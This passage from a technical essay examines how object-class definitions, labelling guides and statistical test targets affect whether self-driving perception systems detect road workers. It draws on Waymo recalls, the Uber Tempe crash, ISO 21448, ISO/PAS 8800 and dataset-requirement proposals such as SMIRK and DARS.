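A single event also ends the test. The company may have to modify the car, and it then has to start again from zero. It can't extend the test instead, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. If the company decides before the test to tolerate one event, it has to drive about 47 million km.

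The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Events occur independently of each other and one at a time.
- The rate stays constant, so the company does not change the software during the test.
- The test routes cover the scenarios that the vehicle can expect to meet in service, in realistic proportions.
- Somebody recognises every event.

The last assumption may fail when a class is unclear. Any company would count a collision with a road worker as an event, but a company that finds near misses by comparing its detector's output with its labels might not count a near miss with one.

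Even when every assumption holds, the result is an average over all driving. Suppose a car meets a kneeling worker in its path once every 10 million km and fails to brake half the time. It fails once per 20 million km, which is half the bound of one per 10 million km, but each worker it meets has a 50% chance of being hit or having to jump clear.

### Reducing the test distance

Driving tens of millions of kilometres is expensive, and the target distance is far higher for rarer events such as deaths. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required distance.

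One way to estimate the risk, given in an annex to ISO 21448, is to multiply the rate of hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that someone is exposed to it, that nobody can prevent the harm, and that the harm is severe. If only one failure to brake in ten injures anyone, a company can tolerate ten times as many failures as injuries, and so drive a tenth of the distance in testing. Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can lead to the same injury, so their contributions have to be added up. They also object to taking the probabilities from existing field data, because the probabilities can depend on the vehicle. A car that uses motorways more often, for instance, will meet more lorries.

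Another method separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the vehicle fails when it does. Suppose a car meets a worker in its path once per 100,000 km, more often than in the previous example, and the company tolerates one failure per 10 million km. The car may then fail in at most 1% of encounters. By the rule of three, about 300 independent encounters without a failure would support this at 95% confidence. The car would have to drive about 30 million km to meet 300 workers on the road, but a test track can supply the encounters much sooner. If the company also has to estimate how often the car meets workers, the error probabilities of the two estimates add up.

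This is probably the most useful method for the road-worker case, as long as the staged encounters resemble real ones. It also requires someone to identify the triggering condition. A company that has never considered road workers as a separate case will not estimate how often its cars meet them.

Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera system and a lidar system each detect people independently, both must fail before the car misses someone. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the systems must not share failure modes. Two detectors trained on labels made with the same guide could both learn to ignore the same workers, even though their sensors differ.

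The remaining proposals include choosing routes with more hazards and correcting for the bias this introduces, extrapolating from near misses to collisions, and replaying old recordings through new software. Researchers widely support testing selected scenarios instead of counting kilometres, but Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how many scenarios are enough. They conclude that none of the alternatives can fully replace road testing, though they acknowledge that their ratings of the methods are subjective. Continental, a supplier that would save money with shorter tests, funded the work and employed some of the researchers. The conclusion is more credible because it goes against the company's financial interest.

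### A target met in one condition

Developers also set targets for individual components, such as a limit on the share of a detector's reports that are wrong. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, asked whether a detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another, such as rain.

The researchers trained groups of four neural networks to find cars in lidar data from KITTI and nuScenes. If the networks' estimates of a car's position differed too much, or their confidence that it existed was too low, the software rejected the detection. The researchers chose the cut-off on data from one condition and applied it unchanged in another, comparing near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and one dataset with the other. A statistical test then showed that the target held, that it did not, or that the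 data were inconclusive.

Lidar frames from one 20-second recording show mostly the same cars, so they are not independent evidence. When each recording was counted as one piece of evidence, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, and the target held in all five. When each frame was counted as independent evidence, 168 tests were conclusive. Under that assumption, at a limit of 10% wrong detections, cut-offs chosen for near objects often failed for distant ones, and cut-offs chosen in clear weather often failed in rain.

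The reason is a version of the rule of three. Showing that an error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence takes at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

independent recordings without an error. The part of nuScenes that they used has 150 recordings, of which 24 are of rain in daylight. So the datasets can't show that a 1% target holds in rain, however many frames they contain.

Some detectors also met the target by reporting few objects, which limits false reports but misses real objects. In the frame-by-frame tests at the 1% limit, the transferred cut-offs that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for missed objects.

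The tests covered only cars, so applying the result to people is an inference, though a reasonable one. A detector has to be tested on kneeling people to show how well it detects them, because its record with walking people is not evidence of that. nuScenes has roughly 9,000 boxes around construction workers, but many show the same worker again because the annotated frames are only half a second apart.

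### How an average hides the road workers

The choice of classes changes a reported error rate. In an invented example, a test set contains 10,000 people on foot, including 200 road workers, and a detector misses 30 of the workers and 50 of the other people.

| People counted | Missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on foot | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Everyone except road workers | 50 | 9,800 | 0.51% |
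| Road workers only | 30 | 200 | 15% |

If the company's limit is 1%, the detector passes whether or not its "pedestrian" class includes the workers. Only the separate figure for workers shows that the detector misses them about 29 times as often as other people.

Excluding the workers from the class is worse than merging them with everyone else. In the merged class, the miss rate reaches 1% once the detector misses 50 workers, a quarter of them, so a very poor detector would fail the test. With workers excluded, the reported rate stays at 0.51% even if the detector misses all 200.

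The merged figure also holds only for this mix of people. On a route through long roadworks, where half the people on foot might be workers, the same detector would miss 7.8% of everyone on foot. Patel and Jung make the general point that a detector that meets a limit in each separate condition also meets it in any mix of those conditions. A detector that meets the limit only on average may not meet it when the mix changes.

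Reporting every conceivable group separately would be impractical. With 200 independent workers, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 11% to 21%, which is precise enough to show a problem. With ten workers, a company could easily see no misses. The company therefore has to choose which groups to collect enough test data for, and it can't choose a group it hasn't identified.

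### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned hazardous scenarios involving closed roads, which were discovered in operation. The company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), does not mention road workers, object classes or labels.

Waymo wrote in its filing that its vehicles might enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed. It attributed this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause empty, so the filing contains no more detail about why the software behaved this way.

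On 11 April one vehicle drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

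The remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that enters one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

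Waymo's engineers must have known that freeways have construction zones, but they apparently had not identified that their vehicles would drive into these particular ones. The Phoenix closures were planned, so whoever planned them had information that the vehicles lacked or did not use. In the standard's terms, the April events moved one scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The May events then revealed another way into a closed zone, past cones instead of signs. This is an interpretation, because the recall followed American law and the filing does not mention ISO 21448.

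Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. When many vehicles run the same software and pass the same closure, one weakness can produce several events within hours. The events are therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the Poisson calculation. A fleet could also cover millions of kilometres without an event because it had not yet encountered a closure that exposes the weakness.

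The problem returned in the autumn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Two incidents prompted the ban (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The regulators called the vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused all US freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

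If the vehicles entered these zones in the same way as in the spring, the June remedy had left a known scenario in Area 2. If they entered in a new way, the incidents came from Area 3, and fixing the earlier scenarios would not have prevented them.

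## Whether safety depends on naming the object

The argument about the kneeling worker starts from the claim that how a vehicle behaves near an object depends on the class its software assigns to that object. One fatal crash shows this dependence in unusual detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing.

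The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right lane when it first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

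| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
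| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the goal associated with its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

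Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

A rough calculation shows how long the software had to get her path right. Uber limited automatic braking to a = 7 m/s² and its build-up to j = 5 m/s³, so full braking took t = a/j = 1.4 seconds to reach. From v = 20 m/s, the distance needed to stop was

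(vt − jt³/6) + (v − jt²/2)² / 2a ≈ 25.7 + 16.3 = 42 metres,

which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. Every prediction before that point had her standing still or moving along the left lane. By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within its limits.

### The other causes in Tempe

The object's class was only one of several causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed video on her phone. An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

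Two design decisions removed further protection. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, because it feared false alarms, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

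After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from classifying her correctly. The retained history alone might have been enough, since it would have shown an object of some kind moving steadily towards the car's lane.

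The Tempe crash therefore supports the first step of the argument for one design, which Uber could change. It is weak evidence about unclear definitions, because most of the legal and dataset definitions compared earlier plainly count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. The detector had a performance insufficiency, and the prediction software had a specification insufficiency because it never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing between crosswalks. The scenario was not unusual either, since Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

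### A pole with a low damage score

In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
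- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the vehicle steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score, which is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. It also left the cause field empty and did not write that the software had mistaken the pole for something else, so it would be wrong to cite this recall as a case of misclassification. The recall does show that detecting an object isn't enough, because the vehicle also has to judge whether to avoid it. A car needs this kind of judgement to drive through a drift of leaves. Software can base it on the object's class, but also on its size, shape or apparent weight.

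A larger recall followed a year later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Its chronology includes 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the objects, but did not distinguish between the two.

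### Avoiding whatever is solid

One objection to the whole argument is that a vehicle can avoid solid objects without naming them. The pole, the gates and the woman in Tempe were all solid. If the vehicle steers around a kneeling worker as it would around a boulder, nobody has to decide whether the worker is a pedestrian.

Engineers can build this idea into perception with an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether each one is filled. The planner then avoids the filled voxels. *LegoOcc++* (2026) summarises two ways to train such a network's geometry without hand-made 3D labels, using either lidar measurements or consistency between views from several cameras. With both methods, a worker whom annotators left unmarked still takes up space in the training data, so the gap in the labelling guide does not affect this part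 of the system.

Current camera-based networks give useful but far from complete results. In *OccAny*, Cao and Vu (2026) trained a network on five driving datasets and tested it on two others. On nuScenes, with cameras facing all around the car, the network found 58.5% of the occupied voxels, and 45% of the voxels it reported as occupied were correct. Its intersection over union (IoU), the number of correctly filled voxels divided by the number filled in either the prediction or the ground truth, was 34%. These figures cover whole scenes, including distant and hidden surfaces, so they don't mean that the network would miss four in ten obstacles just ahead.

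Whole-scene scores are a poor measure of how well a network detects people. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports an IoU of 46.75% for occupied space on another dataset, SemanticKITTI, but only 2.5% for the class "person". A network could leave out every person and barely lower the first figure, because people make up 0.07% of the labelled voxels, while vegetation, roads and buildings make up more than two thirds. The second figure can be low even when the network detects people, because a voxel counts towards it only if the network both fills it and names it correctly. A person whom the network reconstructs perfectly but labels as a pole scores zero.

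An occupancy network can also fail on shapes it has rarely seen. In one scene from Zhang and colleagues, an earlier network reduced unfamiliar clothing to a few scattered voxels, while their own network restored most of it. This is only one example, and the earlier network was trained on class labels, so it doesn't show whether a network trained only on geometry would make the same error. A lidar that measures the surface directly should be less prone to this error, if later software doesn't discard the measurement.

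### Names added after training

A second way around a fixed class list is to use a detector that lets engineers type in class names after training. These detectors rely on a model trained on captioned images, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. If the numbers for an image region are close to those for "road worker", the detector assigns that name to the region. *LOC* (2025) applies the method to occupancy by matching each voxel's features to the numbers for a phrase.

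Cao and Vu tested adding class names, supplied as text, to their occupancy predictions. The mean IoU over all classes was 7.3% on SemanticKITTI and 6.7% on nuScenes. Merging similar classes into broader ones raised it to 13.5% and 10.3%. Some rise was likely because merging makes the task easier, but Cao and Vu also point to classes that are hard to tell apart by name, such as "car" and "other vehicle".

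With open-ended names, a company can add "road worker" to cover the kneeling worker without relabelling its images. But someone still has to notice that the class is missing and think of the phrase, and the phrase may not match what the caption writers meant by it. The automatic labelling systems that never produced the label "rider" may have failed for this reason.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

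Software can also try to detect objects that resemble nothing in its training data, so that the planner can respond cautiously. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, argued that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for such a "supervisor" in camera perception. They tested three supervisors on networks that classify tiny everyday photographs. When they set each supervisor to reject 95% of the unfamiliar photographs from one dataset, it also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones, and a car that treated half of all familiar objects as suspicious could hardly drive.

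Methods for lidar have since improved quickly. The main benchmark with real anomalies, Spotting the Unexpected, contains driving sequences with objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on the road. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2025) reported an average precision of 10.2% on the benchmark's test set for identifying the lidar points on such objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (April 2026) reported 61.3%. Both methods train on artificial anomalies, which the first creates by raising patches of road surface into lumps.

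Whole objects remain harder to detect than individual points. The newer method found 26% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 34% for the older one, although far more of its reports were correct. An object counts as found only if the detected points overlap it well, so some of the misses may be partial detections. False alarms also remain a problem. When the newer method catches 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags 3.3% of the ordinary ones, or 33,000 for every million ordinary points.

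Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, warn that the scenes in this benchmark are simple and contain few anomalies, so results may be worse on busy streets. Camera methods score much higher on their own benchmarks, though scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on a set of visually striking anomalies.

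It's also doubtful whether a kneeling worker would count as unfamiliar. If the training images contained such workers and annotators labeled them as background, the network has learned to treat them as normal background. The April 2026 method partly avoids this problem because, during training, it treats points that annotators excluded from every class as probably anomalous. That would help if annotators excluded the worker, but not if they put the worker in an existing class such as "other object".

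### Learning from what drivers do

End-to-end training relies least on naming objects, because the network learns from recordings of what drivers did. If the drivers slowed for kneeling workers, the network can learn to slow for them even if no one labelled any workers.

The drawback is that workers then influence the training only through the few moments when a driver reacted to one. Suppose this happens in one recorded moment in 100,000. A network that ignores workers will still match the drivers in the other 99,999, so its average error will barely rise. Developers can give rare scenes more weight, but first they need a label or some other way to find them.

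Robotaxi developers differ in how much they rely on naming objects. Tesla reportedly uses an end-to-end design, while Waymo's combines named objects with embeddings. Waymo's recall reports show that damage scores and map edges also affect what its vehicles avoid, so an object's class is only one of several influences. Because these are descriptions of designs rather than test results, they can't show which design is safer around road workers.

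### What keeping clear leaves out

A vehicle that avoids every solid object can still break the law. If a flagger stands beside an empty lane, the vehicle can't determine from the geometry of the scene alone that it has to stop. It also has to wait for a school bus with flashing red lights, even if the road is clear, because children may be about to cross. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its vehicles had stopped for such buses but sometimes set off again before the lights went out. The closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's 2026 recall were also largely open space.

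Some hazards, such as floodwater, are not solid. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns vehicles that, on higher-speed roads, might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. An occupancy network could represent the water as a flat surface, much like the road.

Prediction is a harder case because class-free software can do part of it. It can track a moving shape and extend its path, which would probably have been enough in Tempe, where the woman was already walking. But the kneeling worker has not moved yet, so the planner has reason to allow for a sudden step into the lane only if the software identifies the shape as a person, preferably one at work. As calculated earlier, a car at 40 km/h that waits until the worker is in the lane needs about 18 metres to stop instead of 10.

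A planner could treat every unidentified object as if it might step into the road, but needless braking could make rear-end collisions more common. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit them from behind, though the NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking. Uber had delayed emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When it later removed the delay, it reported no increase in false emergency braking, although by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

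Testing a perception system requires object classes, even if driving does not. To measure how often its vehicles fail to detect people, a company needs a record of where the people were. *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses such a record to count missed pedestrians in distance bands, based on how far the car would travel while braking from 50 km/h. If the car fails to detect someone within 12.5 metres, even emergency braking comes too late. Between 12.5 and 25 metres, hard braking can still prevent a collision, and between 25 and 50 metres, ordinary braking is enough. The calculation requires each person's position and the label "person", but not the person's occupation.

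### A broad class with finer attributes

This suggests a compromise between a long class list and none. The software first determines that something solid is there, then whether it is a person, and then adds attributes such as posture, clothing or role where it can. Each piece of information adds to what the vehicle does:

| What the software has established | What the vehicle adds to its behaviour |
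|---|---|
| Something solid is there | It keeps clear. |
| The object is a person | It slows down, leaves more room and allows for a step in any direction. |
| The person is working on the road | It expects the person to stay for a long time and perhaps step backwards into the lane. |
| The person is directing traffic | It obeys the signals. |

If an attribute is missing, the vehicle uses the row above and drives more cautiously. Suppose the software gives a kneeling figure a probability of 0.35 of being a pedestrian, 0.30 of being a road worker, 0.10 of being a rider and 0.25 of being background. A simple cut-off at 0.5 would discard the detection because no class reaches it. But the probabilities for the three kinds of person add up to 0.75, so a planner that uses only this total will respond to the figure.

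The same reasoning resolves some disputes over labels. If one annotator marks the worker as a pedestrian and another as a road worker, both have marked a person. But if the second annotator leaves the worker unmarked, the worker is also missing from the broad class in that annotator's labels. The guide therefore still has to require a label for every visible person, which is a much easier rule to write than a definition of "pedestrian".

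A "person" class would not have saved the woman in Tempe, because the software never classified her as a person of any kind. That case required a still broader class, such as "anything that might move", and software that keeps an object's history when its class changes. A company that uses a broad "person" class also still needs attributes. It has to label workers separately in its test data, as with the merged class in the nuScenes benchmark.

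Caution about missing attributes also has drawbacks. A vehicle that can't tell whether a person in a vest is directing traffic may stop and wait. Mori and colleagues found very few legal categories for which a cautious guess could safely replace the right answer. A company could refer such cases to a remote operator, but that risks delay. The design is plausible mainly because it degrades gradually, and its advantage on real roads still has to be measured.

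### How much of the objection survives

The objection holds for the simplest version of the running example, in which a worker kneels motionless in an open lane. A vehicle with reliable lidar and a planner that avoids occupied space can stop without identifying the worker, so the 36 missed camera images in the earlier calculation would not lead to a collision. A gap in the labelling guide removes one layer of this vehicle's protection but leaves another, whereas it may remove the only layer in a car that brakes only when a camera recognises a person.

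The objection fails where the vehicle has to act before anything blocks its path, as with a worker about to step backwards or a flagger at the roadside. It also assumes more of camera-based occupancy networks than the published results support. The first step of the argument therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that a vehicle's behaviour near a person depends on the assigned class when the vehicle must predict what that person will do or follow their directions, and whenever its class-free detection fails. The labels then need to identify someone as a person before specifying what that person is doing there.

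## From a hazard to a dataset and labelling requirement

A company that wants its labels to identify every person on the road has to turn that aim into written requirements that annotators can follow and testers can check. ISO 21448 helps with the first part of this work, which is tracing a hazard to a gap in the training data. Under its definitions, such a gap can be a functional insufficiency, as when detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder because nobody in the training data moved that fast. Engineers still have to specify which images to collect, how many, and how to label them.

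In December 2024 ISO published a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its clause on data is about 15 pages long, and the longest part covers the analysis of safety problems in datasets. The document applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, according to ISO, and deals mainly with machine learning. ISO has already marked it for revision.

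ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) explains how the two standards connect. Requirements from ISO 21448 lead to safety requirements for the AI system, which lead to requirements for its dataset. Developers have to link the AI safety requirements and the dataset requirements in both directions. In principle, an engineer could then trace a line in the labelling guide back to the hazard behind it, or start from the hazard and check that some line covers it.

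Their worked example concerns a car that allows hands-off driving only on certain roads. From one SOTIF requirement, they derive nine requirements for the software that checks whether the car is on such a road. One of the nine limits the difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas to 2%. This is a useful model for setting separate targets for different groups of people. None of the nine concerns training data or labels, though.

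### The dataset life cycle

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the life cycle that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for a dataset. It has six stages:

1. Requirements: developers work out what the dataset must contain from the AI system's safety requirements and the ODD.
2. Design: they choose between real, simulated and altered images, and plan how to separate training data from test data.
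3. Implementation: they collect and label the data.
4. Verification: they check that the dataset meets its written requirements.
5. Validation: they check that the dataset suits its intended use.
6. Maintenance: they update the dataset as roads and requirements change.

In the case of the kneeling worker, if the guide omits road workers and annotators follow it perfectly, the dataset still passes verification. Only validation can reveal the problem, and only if someone tests the model on road workers.

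ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends a safety analysis in each of the first three stages. One suitable method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which uses guide words much as MoSAFE does. For the instruction "label every person", the guide words "no" and "wrong" prompt engineers to ask which people might get no label or the wrong class. An engineer who asks these questions about a construction site will probably find the gap. Fault tree analysis, another of the methods, works backwards from a hazard, so it can only find causes of hazards that someone has already listed.

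Abbaspour and colleagues give three sample dataset requirements. One requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. Another requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, and a set of 11,000 images fails because annotators have labelled only 9,500 of them. But the test counts images rather than objects, so an image could pass even if annotators labelled everything in it except the worker.

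The third requirement allows a labelled pedestrian to be at most 70% hidden. The limit may be meant to keep out unreliable labels, but at roadworks it would also exclude people behind barriers and machines, whom a detector needs to learn to recognise. Scholz's experiment showed the same trade-off when he removed ambiguous people from the training data. For road workers, it would be better to require a minimum number of heavily hidden people in the dataset than to set a maximum degree of occlusion.

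None of the three requirements defines a pedestrian. Abbaspour and colleagues do list, among other challenges, that AI systems have to identify concepts, such as road objects, that "lack precise definitions". The method in their framework most likely to expose a missing definition is "error guessing", in which experts choose test cases based on failures they have seen before. Their example is a shadow that software mistakes for an obstacle.

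Abbaspour and colleagues also judged how well published datasets document nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all provide explicit evidence for four of them, including traceability, but only partial evidence for accuracy and completeness. To assess accuracy, they looked for documented annotation rules, quality checks or measured label errors, so accuracy is the property most relevant to an unclear class.

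### From an occluded pedestrian to a label

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) come closer to a full derivation from hazard to label. They point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, but gives no method for connecting that analysis to requirements for the AI. They use a hypothetical case to show how to make the connection.

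An automated vehicle on a straight city street approaches a row of parked vehicles. Between two of them, a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The derivation has seven steps:

1. The hazard is a possible injury to a vulnerable road user, so the safety goal is to prevent collisions with such people.
2. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow down in time.
3. The functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do.
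4. Behind it lies a specification insufficiency, because nobody specified that the ODD has occluded areas that can contain pedestrians.
5. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area.
6. The vehicle therefore needs the ability to respond to occluded vulnerable road users.
7. The training data therefore "must contain labeled occluded areas".

Under the final requirement, annotators label a place instead of a person, because a fully hidden pedestrian does not appear in the image. A company that started from its existing list of classes might have missed this. The first six steps do not depend on AI, so safety engineers can complete them before anyone chooses a model.

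However, the requirement is incomplete as a labelling instruction because it does not define "occluded area". Almost every parked car, tree and bin on a street hides something, so two annotators would mark very different amounts. The requirement also does not specify a number of examples or a test. Nolte and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration, and call for more research on connecting the two kinds of analysis.

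The same steps would work for the kneeling worker if the company's ODD description mentions roadworks. Nolte and colleagues observe that the things a vehicle must interact with are a source of "must-have class labels". A company that lists lane closures in its ODD therefore has a reason to consider the people who will be working inside them.

### SMIRK and its construction worker

An older project completed the whole process, though only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The team built SMIRK as a demonstrator and warns against using it in any real vehicle. Its detector is old, but the data requirements and test results are public and include a construction worker.

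SMIRK is designed for rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera model checks whether it is a pedestrian. Another model, part of a "safety cage", rejects detections that do not resemble the training data, so the car does not brake for cones and boxes.

The requirements cover only pedestrians in upright poses and explicitly exclude people sitting or lying on the road. They do not mention kneeling, which is presumably excluded too. The list of pedestrians came from the simulator's catalogue, which offered men and women in three styles of dress, a boy and a male construction worker, but no girls or female workers. Each figure walks or runs in a straight line in 616 scenarios, so the construction worker is never shown working. One data requirement calls for people standing still,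 but the slowest speed in these scenarios is one metre per second.

The simulator generates the labels, so no annotator can leave the worker out, but he is missing from the training data. Borg and colleagues divided the eight figures between training, internal testing and final verification, and used the worker only in verification. The camera model still missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images. With the safety cage added, misses rose to 2,600, or 3.8%. For the woman in the same data, they rose only from 74 to 87.

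Borg and colleagues report the worker's results under "males", but he was the only man in the verification data. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car. The three human figures in the data appear in identical scenarios, so about a third of the roughly 87,000 images of people at that range should show the worker. That would make his miss rate about 2,600 / 29,000, or 9%, which is above the required maximum of 7%. SMIRK passed because the researchers calculated a single rate of 3.2% for all the data at that range.

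The SMIRK evaluation included a separate check only for children. The only pedestrians in the safety cage's training data were two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so it probably rejected the worker because the clothing was unfamiliar. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single error can last for the rest of the approach. SMIRK braked in time in four scripted test drives with the worker. One computer-generated worker can't show how often a detector would miss real workers, but the overall rate in this test did hide a failure.

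### A form for labelling requirements

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, a Swedish proposal from December 2025, concentrates on the labelling rules themselves. It has two parts. The first is an "annotation negotiation card", which everyone involved, such as a carmaker, its supplier and an annotation company, fills in before labelling starts. The researchers demonstrate it with an invented project for emergency braking in cities:

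| Field on the card | What the parties agree on | Example from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System and model objectives | What the system is for and how labels affect it | Missing any road user within 50 metres is a safety failure. |
| Operational context and representation plan | Where the system works and what the data must include | At least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children |
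| Ethical and legal constraints | Privacy and other legal rules | Blurring of faces and number plates before annotators see the images |
| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | Tools, file formats, classes and attributes | The classes "pedestrian" and "rider", with an attribute for wheelchairs |
| Quality assurance and feedback | Acceptance limits, reviews and questions | More than 99% recall for road users, and a weekly audit of 10% of the labels |
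| Guideline governance | Who owns the rules and how they change | The leader of the data team approves every change. |

The second part is a template for individual rules. Each rule has an identifier, a scenario type, a link to a field on the card, a reason, acceptance criteria and an example image. The rule's wording follows a fixed pattern: when something occurs in a given context, the annotator shall take an action, with an optional constraint. For example, when a pedestrian's lower half is hidden in an urban scene, the annotator shall draw a box around the estimated full body, including the position of the feet. The reason is that path prediction requires the point where the person touches the ground.

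The template has three scenario types:

- Standard scenarios cover ordinary cases, such as how to tell a pedestrian from a rider.
- Edge-case scenarios cover rare or ambiguous cases that still belong in the data. For instance, annotators label a wheelchair user as a rider but add the "wheelchair" attribute, because the person moves more slowly than other riders.
- Exception scenarios cover data that annotators should flag instead of labelling normally, such as an image too blurred to show what class an object belongs to.

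The reason field may be the most useful, because interviewees in the earlier studies thought annotators would do better if they knew what the labels were for.

The researchers evaluated DARS against the 18 kinds of annotation error, and their 44 root causes, that Saeeda and colleagues had identified. By their own mapping, the card addresses 29 of these causes and the template addresses 18. The two overlap on some causes, and neither addresses others, such as tired annotators. The researchers infer that many errors come from poor agreement between the parties rather than careless labelling.

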